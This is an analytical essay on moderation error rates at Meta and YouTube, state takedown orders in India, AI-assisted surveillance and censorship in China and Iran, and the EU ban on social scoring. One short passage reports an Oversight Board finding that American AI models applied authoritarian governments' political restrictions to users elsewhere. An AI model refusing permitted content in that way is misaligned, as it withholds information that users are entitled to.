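Error rates need a denominator, and companies can choose one that makes them look good. Imagine a platform that receives a billion posts a day, of which one in 1,000 breaks a rule. That makes a million bad posts and 999 million harmless ones. If the platform announces an error rate of 1%, it could mean any of the following:

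| What the 1% describes | Result each day |
|---|---|
| Share of harmless posts that the software removes | About 10 million wrongful removals |
| Share of removals that are mistakes, if it removes a million posts | 10,000 wrongful removals |
| Share of bad posts that it misses | 10,000 bad posts stay up |

Under the first meaning, about nine in ten of the posts the software removed would be harmless, even if it also caught 99% of the bad posts.

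Meta reports the second kind of error by publishing its *precision*, the percentage of removals that were correct. In mid-2026 this averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. At Facebook's rate, a million removals would include about 90,000 mistakes. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta described the same mistakes both as about one in ten of the posts it removed and as fewer than one in 1,000 of all posts. Both figures are correct, but the second sounds much better because it includes the vast number of ordinary posts that no moderator would ever have removed.

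Precision also leaves out the posts a platform should have removed but didn't, so a company can raise it by acting only on obvious cases. Meta's own reviewers judge whether its removals were correct. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), they check whether each post in a sample of removed posts broke Meta's rules, sometimes with a second reviewer and a third to settle disagreements. Removing a post under an unfair rule still counts as correct. The explanation also reverses its example, saying that 98–99% precision means 9,800 to 9,900 of every 10,000 removals were wrong, when it means that many were correct.

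An average over three or six months can also hide a short rise in errors. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called "a very brief period". Outside checks find much higher error rates, but they cover only disputed cases. Independent appeal bodies in the EU overturned platforms' decisions in 52% of the disputes they resolved, according to eucrim's *Two Years of the Digital Services Act*.

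### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020, YouTube sent many of its human reviewers home because of Covid-19 and let software remove more videos without a person checking them. It had to either leave up more harmful videos or remove more harmless ones, and it chose to remove more.

| | January–March 2020 | April–June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | About 166,000 | About 325,000 |
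| Successful appeals | About 41,000 (25%) | About 161,000 (49%) |

Users appealed just under 3% of removals in each period, but their appeals succeeded twice as often in the second. This is good evidence that the extra removals were less accurate. YouTube began bringing reviewers back later that year.

The true error rate is unknown. YouTube restored 1.4% of the videos it removed in the second period, so at least that many removals were mistakes by its own standards. If the removals nobody appealed were wrong as often as the ones people did appeal, the error rate would be close to half. It was probably well below that, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. But creators also had less reason to appeal, because YouTube usually did not issue a *strike*, a penalty that can lead to the loss of a channel, when software removed a video without human review.

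YouTube changed its threshold at the same time as it cut human review, so the episode can't separate the effects of the two.

### Meta stops looking for lesser violations

Meta reduced its automated moderation in January 2025. It continued to search for illegal content and severe violations but relied more on user reports for lesser ones. It also switched off some automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the threshold for removal in others, and sometimes required several reviews before removing a post. The company estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, excluding action against large spam attacks. Since it was removing millions of posts a day, that would mean at least hundreds of thousands of mistakes daily.

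Meta's moderation mistakes in the United States fell by half by the end of March 2025. By the summer they were down by more than 75%, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). SMEX, a digital rights group, points out that this is partly because Meta was looking for fewer violations. Meta removed about 1.6 billion items in the first quarter of 2025, down from nearly 2.4 billion in the previous quarter, according to *Meta’s Free-Expression Shift Slashes Content Takedowns as Harmful Posts Increase*, from the news summary site Particle.news. But precision also seems to have improved, from between 80% and 90% in December 2024 to just over 90% in 2026. Removing fewer posts at random would not raise precision, though Meta may have calculated the two figures differently.

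The harm side is harder to assess. Meta measures it by *prevalence*, an estimate of how often people see content that breaks its rules. The largest change on Facebook was in violent and graphic content:

| Period | Prevalence | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Early 2025 | About 0.09% | More such posts, and its efforts to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Reviewers labelled samples differently |
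| Late 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection software |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the real world |

By these figures, violent content was about three times as common in mid-2026 as before the change, though each report described prevalence as steady in most areas. It is unclear how much of the rise the new policy caused. Meta admitted that its efforts to reduce mistakes had increased violent content in the second quarter of 2025. However, the new labelling method makes the later figures hard to compare with the earlier ones, and wars or attacks can increase violent content under any policy. Bullying and harassment rose only slightly at first, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%.

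Prevalence also doesn't reflect the effect of changing the rules. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that Meta rewrote its hate speech policies to allow some posts targeting immigrants and LGBTQ people. Users may now see more of these posts, but the posts no longer count as violations.

### Arabic and Hebrew

A platform with a low average error rate can still treat one group much worse than another. The best-known evidence concerns Meta's moderation during the fighting between Israel and Hamas in May 2021. The Oversight Board recommended a review, and Meta commissioned one from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published its findings in September 2022.

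BSR found that Meta wrongly removed more Arabic content than Hebrew content per user. Meta's software also flagged potentially rule-breaking posts at a much higher rate in Arabic. One reason was that Meta had a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so it probably removed too much Arabic content and missed too much hostile speech in Hebrew. The Arabic classifier was probably also less accurate for the Palestinian dialect, and Meta sent some posts to reviewers who did not know that dialect.

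Instagram hid #AlAqsa from searches while people were posting about police raids on Al-Aqsa, one of Islam's holiest mosques. The mistake came from a list of blocked hashtags, not a model. A worker at an outsourcing company had added #AlAqsa to the list after confusing the mosque's name with that of an armed group.

BSR found no sign that Meta intended to favour either side, but it concluded that the company's policies had a discriminatory effect. Some of the imbalance reflected US law, because Meta bans praise of organisations that the US lists as terrorist, and many of the groups active in Palestinian politics are on that list.

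Meta introduced a Hebrew classifier after the review, but The Wall Street Journal reported in October 2023 that the company wasn't using it on Instagram comments for lack of data. After Hamas attacked Israel that month, Meta also lowered the certainty required to hide potentially hostile comments from the usual 80% to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories. If the classifier's estimates were accurate, most comments scored near 25% would be harmless. Meta described the change as a temporary response to a surge in hateful comments.

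Human Rights Watch collected 1,050 cases of suppressed content from October and November 2023. All but one involved peaceful content supporting Palestinians. Because the organisation had asked people to submit their experiences, the cases document real mistakes but can't show how common they were.

No published data show whether the gap has closed. The precision rates Meta reports for 2026 are global averages for each platform. EU law requires the largest platforms to report the accuracy of their automated moderation for each language, but only for the EU's official languages, which include neither Arabic nor Hebrew.

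### Do platforms target conservatives?

Many American conservatives believe platforms punish them for their politics. Mosleh and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, tracked 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared the hashtag #Trump2020 and half #VoteBidenHarris2020. By mid-2021, Twitter had suspended the Trump supporters at 4.4 times the rate of the Biden supporters.

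But the Trump supporters had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites. Because professional fact-checkers might lean left, the researchers also used ratings from politically balanced groups of ordinary people and from Republicans alone, and the difference remained. They found a similar association between conservatism and sharing low-quality news in seven other data sets from Twitter, Facebook and survey experiments, covering 16 countries. A neutral rule against low-quality news would affect more conservatives, so a higher suspension rate doesn't prove bias.

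The study doesn't rule out bias either. The researchers could not see why Twitter suspended each account, and some users may have lost theirs for reasons unrelated to news. The Trump supporters' accounts were also more likely to be bots, and Twitter removed tens of thousands of accounts linked to the QAnon conspiracy theory after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. In addition, a link to an unreliable site doesn't necessarily lead to a false story.

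Critics can also object to the choice of rule. A platform that polices misinformation strictly and other kinds of abuse loosely will burden one side more, even if it applies each rule fairly. Individual decisions can be wrong too. In October 2020, three weeks before the presidential election, Twitter blocked links to a New York Post story about candidate Joe Biden's son Hunter, and its chief executive later called this a mistake. An average over 9,000 accounts is of little use in judging a single decision like that one.

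Twitter's ranking seems to have favoured the right, if anything. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2022) compared users whose feeds were ranked by the algorithm with a control group who saw posts in chronological order. In six of seven countries, the algorithm increased the reach of mainstream right-wing politicians more than that of left-wing ones. Both studies use data from before Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and renamed it X, so they don't show whether the platform favours either side now.

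### When the state gives the order

Platforms also hide posts that their own rules allow but a country's law prohibits. Meta counts these separately, and the total for the second half of 2025 was over 27 million. Indonesia accounted for more than 23 million and India for about 41,000. Most of Indonesia's earlier restrictions concerned gambling, so a large number isn't proof of political censorship. *Blocked, never told why*, by Surya and Usmani, reports that India's figure rose to 5.44 million in the first half of 2026, 194 times the figure for the same period a year earlier.

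Indian officials send most of their takedown orders through Sahyog, a portal that the home ministry launched in October 2024 to automate the process. An authorised official identifies a post, and the portal sends a notice to the platform. If the platform leaves the post up, it can lose its legal immunity for what its users say. The Wire reports that the portal's manual describes no independent review before an official orders a takedown.

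In February 2026 the government cut the deadline for complying with takedown orders from 36 hours to three. According to Dureja's *1 takedown order every 68 seconds*, Meta then connected its systems to Sahyog so that they can remove a post named in an order without a separate human review. This requires no AI, because an official has already chosen the post.

Dureja cites figures from The Indian Express showing nearly 195,000 orders to Instagram, Facebook and YouTube between March and July 2026. In the year to October 2025, officials sent 2,312 orders through Sahyog to 19 platforms. Business Today's *India seeks takedown of nearly 3 lakh social media posts* (2026) reports that the government counted 298,000 links for March to July, with state governments responsible for more than 82%. An order can cover hundreds of posts, but if both counts are right, the average order covered fewer than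 two links.

Even 298,000 links is far below Meta's 5.44 million restrictions, although the periods differ slightly. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, suggests this is because Meta has been restricting content without waiting for orders. Such removals fall between moderation and censorship, because no official has asked Meta to remove the particular post, but the company would probably have left it up if the law had not made that risky.

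India's government says everything it flagged was linked to cybercrime or other unlawful activity, and much of it probably was. The country's cybercrime centre mainly reports fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. But the surge in orders coincided with large student protests, and users reported losing posts that supported the protests or criticised the government's fuel policy. The Cockroach Janata Party, a satirical movement with 24.8 million Instagram followers, temporarily lost its account in India after a protest on July 20, and its founder blamed Prime Minister Narendra Modi. Users in India can't easily check such claims because Meta, citing legal obligations, generally doesn't tell them which authority asked for a restriction.

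In August, the government asked Meta to make sure people review takedowns by AI, because removing posts by keyword can catch legitimate ones, according to Business Standard's *Need a human touch* (2026). The government's own three-hour deadline makes such a review harder.

The courts have not settled whether Sahyog is lawful. X argues that officials can order blocking only under another section of India's internet law, section 69A, which has procedural safeguards. A judge in Karnataka dismissed its case in September 2025, partly because an American company cannot claim a right to free speech that the constitution gives to Indian citizens. JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls the court's reasoning weak and notes that the constitution's guarantee of equality does apply to foreign companies. X appealed. It told the court that it had complied with most of the government removal requests it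 received in the first half of 2025 (26,641 of 29,118).

On July 22, 2026, the Supreme Court paused X's appeal and three other challenges to the government's Sahyog portal while it considers the government's request to move them all there, according to Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. The Bombay High Court had adjourned two of the four indefinitely in September. In a separate case, X has asked the Gujarat High Court to change a direction requiring X to join the portal, as LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports.

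Users have had some success in the meantime. On October 5, the Punjab and Haryana High Court ruled that authorities who send a platform a takedown notice must also give the user a copy, according to Bar & Bench's *Social media users must be given copy of takedown order*. The court also cancelled a police order against a news company's Facebook page because the officer who issued it was too junior. The legal news site LiveLaw is challenging mandatory automated blocking and wants Instagram to restore two videos that reported on Supreme Court proceedings. On November 19, the Delhi High Court agreed to hear from the other side in that case.

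## What does AI add to control, and where does it fall short?

AI has made it much easier for governments to recognise people they already know about and to sort far more text than officials could read. There is little evidence that it can pick out future troublemakers among people with no record. Governments could do most of what AI does before, but they needed more people and more time.

| Ability | Without AI | What AI can add |
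|---|---|---|
| Recognising known people | Officers with photographs, identity checks | Comparing every passing face with a list |
| Joining records | Matching ID numbers in databases | Linking records that share no number |
| Sorting content | Keyword lists and human readers | Sorting by meaning, including in images |
| Predicting behaviour | Informants, lists of past offenders | Risk scores for people with no record |
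| Generating text | Paid commentators | More posts, in more languages |
| Replacing human watchers | Hiring more of them | Fewer people for the same amount of watching |

### Recognising known people

When police look for wanted people, facial recognition removes the limit of how many faces an officer can remember. In 2019, for example, the Moscow metro's surveillance system identified Nikolay Glukhin, an activist who had demonstrated alone. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) cite his case in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* and accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and wants to confirm who someone is. Even then, people can defeat the cameras, as protesters in Hong Kong did with masks, umbrellas and laser pointers.

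Glukhin's case doesn't show whether facial recognition reduces protest. The best evidence on that comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of China that combined two datasets. The first covers 9,267 events of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from GDELT, a project that uses software to extract events from news reports. The events include protests, demands (such as calls for a leader to go) and threats (such as a threatened boycott). By the paper's averages, about a quarter were protests.

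The second set covers purchases. The economists searched almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for deals with any of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition. They found 28,023 such contracts from police forces and other security bodies. In one from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

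Police bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest, which makes it hard to tell whether the purchases worked. Places with more unrest also have more facial recognition, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protests.

The economists avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people gather but can't be chosen by the police. They took 18 measurements, such as rain, wind and thunder, and used a statistical method to find the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when there was unrest elsewhere in China. Then they checked whether weather that favoured unrest led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

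Favourable weather led to fewer extra events where police had more facial recognition. If such weather, while protests are going on elsewhere, leads to 100 extra events in cities where police have an average amount of facial recognition, the same weather leads to about 75 in cities where they have one standard deviation more, which is a typical difference between places. Where police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, the reduction was at least half. Cameras alone had no clear effect, perhaps because somebody still had to recognise the people in the pictures.

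The economists found that AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, did not have the same effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect some cities being richer or better run. Earlier unrest and police hiring didn't explain it either.

The one-quarter reduction linked to facial recognition applies only to the extra unrest that comes with favourable weather, not to protest overall. In average weather, more facial recognition made almost no difference, and places with more of both AI and cameras had more unrest, possibly because troubled places buy more of both. The statistical evidence is moderate. In two of the four versions of the main calculation, chance alone could produce an effect this large more than one time in 20.

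The design has other weaknesses. Although the weather is random, the purchases are not, so a police force that buys facial recognition may also be recruiting more informants, which the economists could not measure. The contracts don't show whether police used what they bought, and some may have been for other products from the same companies. The unrest data come from the news, so if police with better technology are also better at keeping protests out of the news, some of the apparent fall in unrest could be a fall in reporting. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

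Beraja and colleagues argue that repression and innovation reinforce each other. In the two years after winning a first police contract in a place with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products, an increase of almost half. It also became three times as likely to start exporting. They don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability.

No one appears to have repeated the test of unrest with newer data or in another country. The cameras and software in the study are now at least six years old, so the effect today could be larger, or smaller if people have learned to avoid the cameras.

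### Identification without obedience

Anastasopoulos and Lian report that in Iran, by contrast, women kept defying the dress code in public despite AI surveillance. The code requires women to cover their hair and bodies, and after the "Women, Life, Freedom" protests began in 2022, the government installed street cameras that use AI to detect those who break it. In January 2026, millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that the government survived because it used live ammunition and foreign militias, not because of its technology, and that the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

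Police can use cameras to identify people who break a rule, but someone still has to punish them, and people have to fear the punishment enough to obey. If 5,000 women in one district go out with their hair uncovered on the same day, the police could identify every one of them and still be unable to question them all.

The account gives no figures for how many women the cameras identified or how many obeyed because of them. Without the cameras, even more women might have stopped covering their hair. The police could also use recordings to find protesters months later.

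### Joining records

Joining records is a powerful form of surveillance, but much of it requires no AI. If two databases both contain national ID numbers, an ordinary program can match them. Xinjiang's police platform linked its data to individual people this way.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a more recent attempt. The company banned a ChatGPT user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who wanted help writing a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records and warn officials when people in this category were travelling. A simple search for names that appear in both sets of records could do most of this without an AI model. OpenAI could not tell whether anyone built the system.

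AI could help link records that don't share an ID number. It might match a face on a video to a police file, or recognise that two spellings of a Uyghur name in Chinese characters refer to one person. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much this adds to what police can already do with ID numbers. In a country that requires ID for train tickets, hotel rooms and phone cards, the law has already linked most records.

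### Sorting content when people are afraid to speak

Models that learn from examples can catch posts that keyword filters miss, provided they have good examples.

The historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in 2018 that AI could turn the concentration of information from a weakness of dictatorships into an advantage. *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be* (Farrell, 2023) replies that dictatorships have trouble collecting honest information in the first place. Citizens hide what they think and officials adjust the figures that affect their careers, so a model trained on such data will repeat the distortions.

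Eddie Yang, a political scientist, tested part of this argument on Chinese censorship. By Farrell's account, Yang used a model from a Chinese social media company to score the political sensitivity of 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter. Yang's *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* reports that AI censors less accurately where there is more repression, and that the drop is larger during political crises.

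AI censorship works worst when a government needs it most, probably because people censor themselves. Suppose workers in a city are too afraid to write openly about strikes. Their posts then give a model almost no examples of what an angry striker would say. When a factory closes and thousands of people suddenly speak plainly, the model doesn't flag many of their posts as dangerous.

Adding Chinese-language posts from Twitter, where people could write more freely, improved the model significantly, while adding more posts from the same censored sites hardly helped. In *Authoritarianism Could Poison AI*, Yang (2024) notes the irony that open societies may supply the data that make censorship more efficient.

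Foreign data are not a perfect substitute, because people on Twitter don't use the same coded language as people on Weibo. Law therefore advises Chinese users of Western platforms to write as plainly as possible, so that they don't supply examples of the codes people use at home. He also notes that some protests contain no words for a filter to detect. In November 2022, for example, demonstrators against China's Covid-19 rules held up blank sheets of paper.

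Yang began this research before LLMs were widely used, and LLMs may have weakened his conclusion. They are usually trained on much uncensored text from around the world, the kind of data that helped most in his experiment. They may still miss new slang or jokes that depend on very recent news. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current LLMs.

*AI-tocracy* (Cao, Li and Yue, 2025), which shares its title with the economists' paper but covers a different subject, suggests that accuracy may not be the best way to judge these systems. The researchers tested a censorship system sold by a leading Chinese internet company and found that its decisions differed notably from those of human censors. They concluded that its main strength was profiling users and categorising information on a large scale. Such a system can help officials decide where to look even if it judges individual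 posts poorly.

### What it costs to read a million messages

LLMs have made it very cheap to read messages, so a government can afford to check ones that were never worth an official's time. Companies charge for LLMs by the *token*, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Suppose a model sorts a million messages into categories. If each message is 100 tokens long, the instructions sent with it add 300, and the reply is 10, the model reads 400 million tokens and writes 10 million. Small commercial models in 2025 cost roughly $0.10 per million tokens read and $0.40 per million written, so the job would cost about $44. A model 50 times as expensive would cost about $2,200.

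Human reviewers in China are cheap too. A worker at a major search engine said in 2024 that frontline reviewers check more than 10,000 items a day, according to ChinaFile's *Service-Level Censorship*. At 10,000 a day, one reviewer would need 100 working days to check a million messages. At the usual salary of 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month, that would cost $1,900 to $3,800 in wages.

| Who reads a million messages | Approximate cost |
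|---|---|
| Small LLM | $44 |
| LLM at 50 times the price | $2,200 |
| Chinese reviewers, at 10,000 items a day | $1,900–$3,800 |

The small model is therefore about 40 to 90 times cheaper than people, while the expensive one costs about the same. These are rough estimates. They leave out offices, managers and engineers, as well as the hardware a police force has to buy if it runs a model on its own computers. The comparison also favors the human reviewers, because it assumes they spend less than three seconds on each item.

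Mistakes add to the cost. Suppose a platform uses the small model on a billion messages a day, for about $44,000, and the model wrongly flags 1% of them. Those 10 million false alarms would occupy 1,000 reviewers, whose wages would add roughly $19,000 to $38,000 a day and could make up a third or more of the total cost.

The saving matters most for messages that nobody would have paid a person to read. In a town of 50,000 people who each send 20 messages a day, a small model could read everything for about $44 a day. The police would first need access to the messages. Chinese platforms can read most of what passes through them, but on an app with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read the messages.

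### Attempts to use commercial models for monitoring

Officials and contractors in China have tried to use American chatbots to develop monitoring tools, mostly for design work and paperwork. The public evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's reports on accounts it has banned.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025) describes users, apparently in China, who used or tried to use models from OpenAI and another American lab in connection with an apparent surveillance operation. They asked ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for the "Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant", a tool for monitoring social media. OpenAI saw no evidence that the tool itself ran on its models.

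That October, OpenAI reported on another user, who wanted project plans for a social media "probe" that would search X, Facebook, Instagram, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube for extremist speech and for ethnic, religious and political content. The user said the client was a government. Other users asked ChatGPT who was funding an X account critical of China and who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT gave them only public information, which answered neither question.

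OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) describes the most recent case. Users whose vocabulary suggested links to China's public security system asked ChatGPT to design a system that would automatically collect "harmful" posts by "key persons", the police term for people on watch lists. It would also download their videos for analysis and send warnings. ChatGPT gave about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing data but did not explain how to collect it.

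ChatGPT was not used for the surveillance itself in any of these cases, partly because OpenAI can see only what happens on its own service. A police force can download an open-weight model and run it on its own machines, where no foreign company can ban it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) reports that a user linked to Chinese law enforcement claimed teams in one province had experimented with two Chinese language models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, and with YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this.

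OpenAI also has a reason to publicise Chinese misuse, because it competes with Chinese developers and promotes what it calls "democratic AI". But its investigators found posts online that matched some of what the users described, including a rare hashtag.

### Predicting who is a threat

Police watch lists cover people officials already suspect. Predictive software is meant to find dangerous people who are not on these lists. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that it can never do this reliably because, whatever threshold a government chooses, it can reduce false alarms only by missing more real opponents. They call this the "autocrat's calibration dilemma."

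Their example resembles the Harbin one, with ten real threats among a million people. A test that is right about 99% of the threats and 99% of everyone else again flags about 10,000 innocent people. Improving the test to 99.99% makes a large difference:

| | 99% accurate | 99.99% accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Real threats flagged | About 10 | About 10 |
| Innocent people flagged | About 10,000 | About 100 |
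| Chance that a flagged person is a threat | About 1 in 1,000 | About 1 in 11 |

Even the better test is wrong about most of the people it flags, but it creates much less work. If police spend two hours on each person flagged, the first test would keep about ten officers busy for a year, while the second would occupy one officer for less than six weeks. Anastasopoulos and Lian write that no amount of processing power can change this arithmetic. A more accurate model would change it a great deal, although its users would still have to choose between the two kinds of mistake.

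There is no public evidence that any police force can predict political behaviour with 99.99% accuracy, or even 99%. A model could also become less accurate after the police start using it. People leave their phones at home once they know the police track them, and local officials may hide alerts that make their district look unstable, or invent some to look vigilant.

The argument also depends on false alarms harming the government. Anastasopoulos and Lian expect them to overload the police and turn ordinary people against the state. False alarms are less of a problem for a government that regards a whole group as suspect. In Xinjiang, wrongly detained people had little power to hold officials accountable. Some rulers may even want false alarms, because arrests that seem arbitrary frighten everyone else.

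A government can also treat a flag as a reason to investigate someone rather than arrest them. The police could run a second test on the 10,000 people flagged by the first. If it were also 99% accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's, only about 100 innocent people would still be flagged, along with nearly all the real threats. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that human checks create a bottleneck, but an LLM could now do the second test by reading each person's messages and file. A second test would help much less if both tests relied on the same misleading facts, such as a relative abroad.

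Their main evidence comes from China's Covid-19 controls, which the government enforced rigidly for almost three years and then dropped suddenly in December 2022, after protests. They call this pattern "threshold whiplash". The case is a weak test of their argument, because the protesters were angry about lockdowns that affected everybody, not mainly about software that misjudged individuals. They also cite the red health codes in Henan, but officials there gave depositors those codes deliberately, so a threshold did not cause the problem.

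The dilemma therefore applies best to a government that wants to find a few hidden opponents without angering everyone else. It does less to protect people whom a government is willing to punish by mistake.

Surveillance can also work without being accurate. Anastasopoulos and Lian describe a "panopticon bluff", in which people obey because they believe the system sees everything. They suggest publicising the system's failures so that people are less afraid, but they don't discuss the risk that someone who concludes the cameras don't work may be caught by a working camera.

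### Generating text

Governments paid people to post propaganda and harass critics long before chatbots existed. AI makes the writing cheaper and the translations better, but getting people to read the result is still hard.

OpenAI found that a Chinese law enforcement user had asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on what police called "cyber special operations", a campaign against dissidents and foreign politicians. One report said the unit had published more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of them, or 0.3%, received more than 300 shares or comments. When the user asked for help discrediting the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, ChatGPT refused. The campaign apparently went ahead with other tools, but its YouTube videos had single-digit view counts.

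Harassment can harm its target without reaching a large audience. The user's reports described a fake obituary and gravestone photos for Jie Lijian, a living dissident, and matching material did spread online in 2023. They also described provoking another critic, Hui Bo, into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI found his account restricted when it checked in November 2025, but could not confirm that the complaints were the cause or determine how much of the campaign relied on AI.

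Text can also influence people through models trained on it, as Waight and colleagues found with Chinese state media. A related problem is what models refuse to write. According to Fortune (2026), the Oversight Board found that American models sometimes applied authoritarian countries' political restrictions to users elsewhere. The Board calls this "censorship-by-proxy". It could give a government influence over readers abroad who would never look at its propaganda accounts.

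### Replacing human watchers

The best evidence that AI replaces human watchers comes from Beraja and colleagues, who found that Chinese police forces hired significantly fewer people in the year after they bought facial recognition, and that a larger share of the new recruits had desk jobs. The software seems to have replaced some patrol work and created work for people who check its results. The study measured hiring, not the total number of officers, so it doesn't show that police forces shrank.

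Much of the system still depends on people. Pei's research describes Chinese surveillance as labour-intensive, and platforms still need reviewers to make political judgments. ChinaFile counts more than 3,000 companies that exist only to supply these workers to other firms. The "cyber special operations" reports claimed 300 operators in one province, even though the teams had AI.

It is unclear whether AI has made control cheaper overall. Law cites a Taiwanese research institute's estimate that China spent 1,331.7 billion yuan (about $198.5 billion) on domestic security in 2019, more than its official military budget. That was before police could use modern LLMs, and no comparable recent figure seems to be available. A government might also spend any savings on watching more people.

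Human watchers are also less useful to a government because they can go easy on people, as some tired officials in Xinjiang did by 2019. An LLM handling the same cases would not get tired, and the government could instruct it not to make exceptions.

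## Do bans and court rulings stop population scoring?

Courts have stopped some scoring systems, and the European Union has banned the kind of score that people fear most. But by early December 2026 no authority appeared to have announced a penalty under that ban, and some governments have continued scoring people after losing in court.

### What the EU ban covers

The ban is Article 5(1)(c) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has applied since February 2, 2025, to companies as well as governments. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published that month, set out three conditions, and a system is illegal only if it meets all of them:

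1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system evaluates or classifies people "over a certain period of time", based on their social behaviour or their personal characteristics.
3. The score leads, or could lead, to worse treatment. This treatment must either occur in a social context unrelated to the one the data came from, or be unjustified or out of proportion to what the person did.

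The first condition excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, because such software is not an AI system according to the Act's preamble. The ban therefore does not cover an ordinary blacklist, however harsh its effects.

The second condition is broad. A score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and social behaviour includes volunteering, paying debts and obeying traffic rules. A single rating based on one specific situation usually doesn't count. But if cameras in a refugee camp collect data for weeks and software uses it to judge who might run away, the system meets the condition.

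Under the third condition, worse treatment can be as mild as an extra inspection. A system can still be illegal even if an official makes the final decision, as long as the score played an important enough part in it.

One of the Commission's examples of an illegal system almost exactly matches the popular picture of China. In the example, a government rates citizens on their social lives, online activity, purchases and record of paying bills on time, and people with low scores have trouble travelling, renting a flat or finding work.

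### A point scheme, a welfare score and a credit score

| | City point scheme | Welfare risk score | Credit score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system? | Not if it only adds up fixed points | Yes, if learned from data | Yes, if learned from data |
| Rates people over time? | Yes | Usually | Usually |
| Unrelated or disproportionate treatment? | Often | Depends on the data and the penalty | Not if it uses financial data to decide on loans |
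| Banned? | Probably, if it uses AI | Sometimes | Normally not |

The Commission describes an illegal scheme that closely resembles Meritown's. In it, a city uses AI to score residents' trustworthiness, taking off points for too little volunteering, late library books and rubbish left out on the wrong day. The city then withdraws benefits from low scorers or watches them more closely. Meritown adds up points from a rulebook, so a European city that copied it without AI would probably not break this ban, though it could break data protection or discrimination law.

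Schemes that only give rewards are harder to classify. The Commission notes that treating some people better can mean treating others worse, for example in the queue for housing. But it allows an online shop to offer faster returns to customers who rarely send things back, since everyone else can still use the standard process.

For welfare scores, the choice of data matters most. An agency may estimate fraud risk from lawfully collected data relevant to the benefit, but not from a spouse's nationality, social media behaviour or performance at work if these have no apparent connection to fraud. If Rotterdam ran its old model today, it would struggle to justify inputs such as language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. The city could reply that it collected much of the data while running the same welfare programme, so that data did not come from an unrelated context.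 A court would then have to decide whether the city's treatment of people was justified.

A lender may score customers on their income, spending and debts if it follows consumer protection law. It may not refuse a housing loan because of unrelated personal characteristics. EU consumer credit rules also forbid lenders from taking information from social networks to assess whether a borrower can repay.

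### What falls outside the ban

The ban protects only people, so it would not normally cover grades like those China gives companies. It also does not cover ratings that users give one another, such as stars for a driver, unless an AI system combines them with other data to judge the person. The mutual ratings in "Nosedive" might therefore be partly legal.

Police may score people using data from many parts of their lives if the data is relevant to fighting crime and the consequences are proportionate, which gives them more freedom than a welfare office. Article 5(1)(d) separately bans them from predicting that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. This would probably rule out a terrorism prediction system like the one Harbin's police wanted. However, the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, and a government might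 try to describe such a system that way.

A government can also pass a law that specifies which data is relevant to a particular evaluation. The Commission treats compliance with such laws as a sign that a scoring system is legitimate, although the laws must respect EU law. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the ban means.

### Has anyone been penalised?

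A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides whether its public bodies can be fined, which is a weakness in a ban aimed largely at governments.

The EU's ban on social scoring took effect long before most member states were ready to enforce it. In March 2026, the European Commission's list of national contact points covered only 8 of the 27 member states (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). In May, the Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) stated that the enforcement rules would apply only from August 2, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says those rules applied a year earlier, but the Forum had found no action under the social scoring ban.

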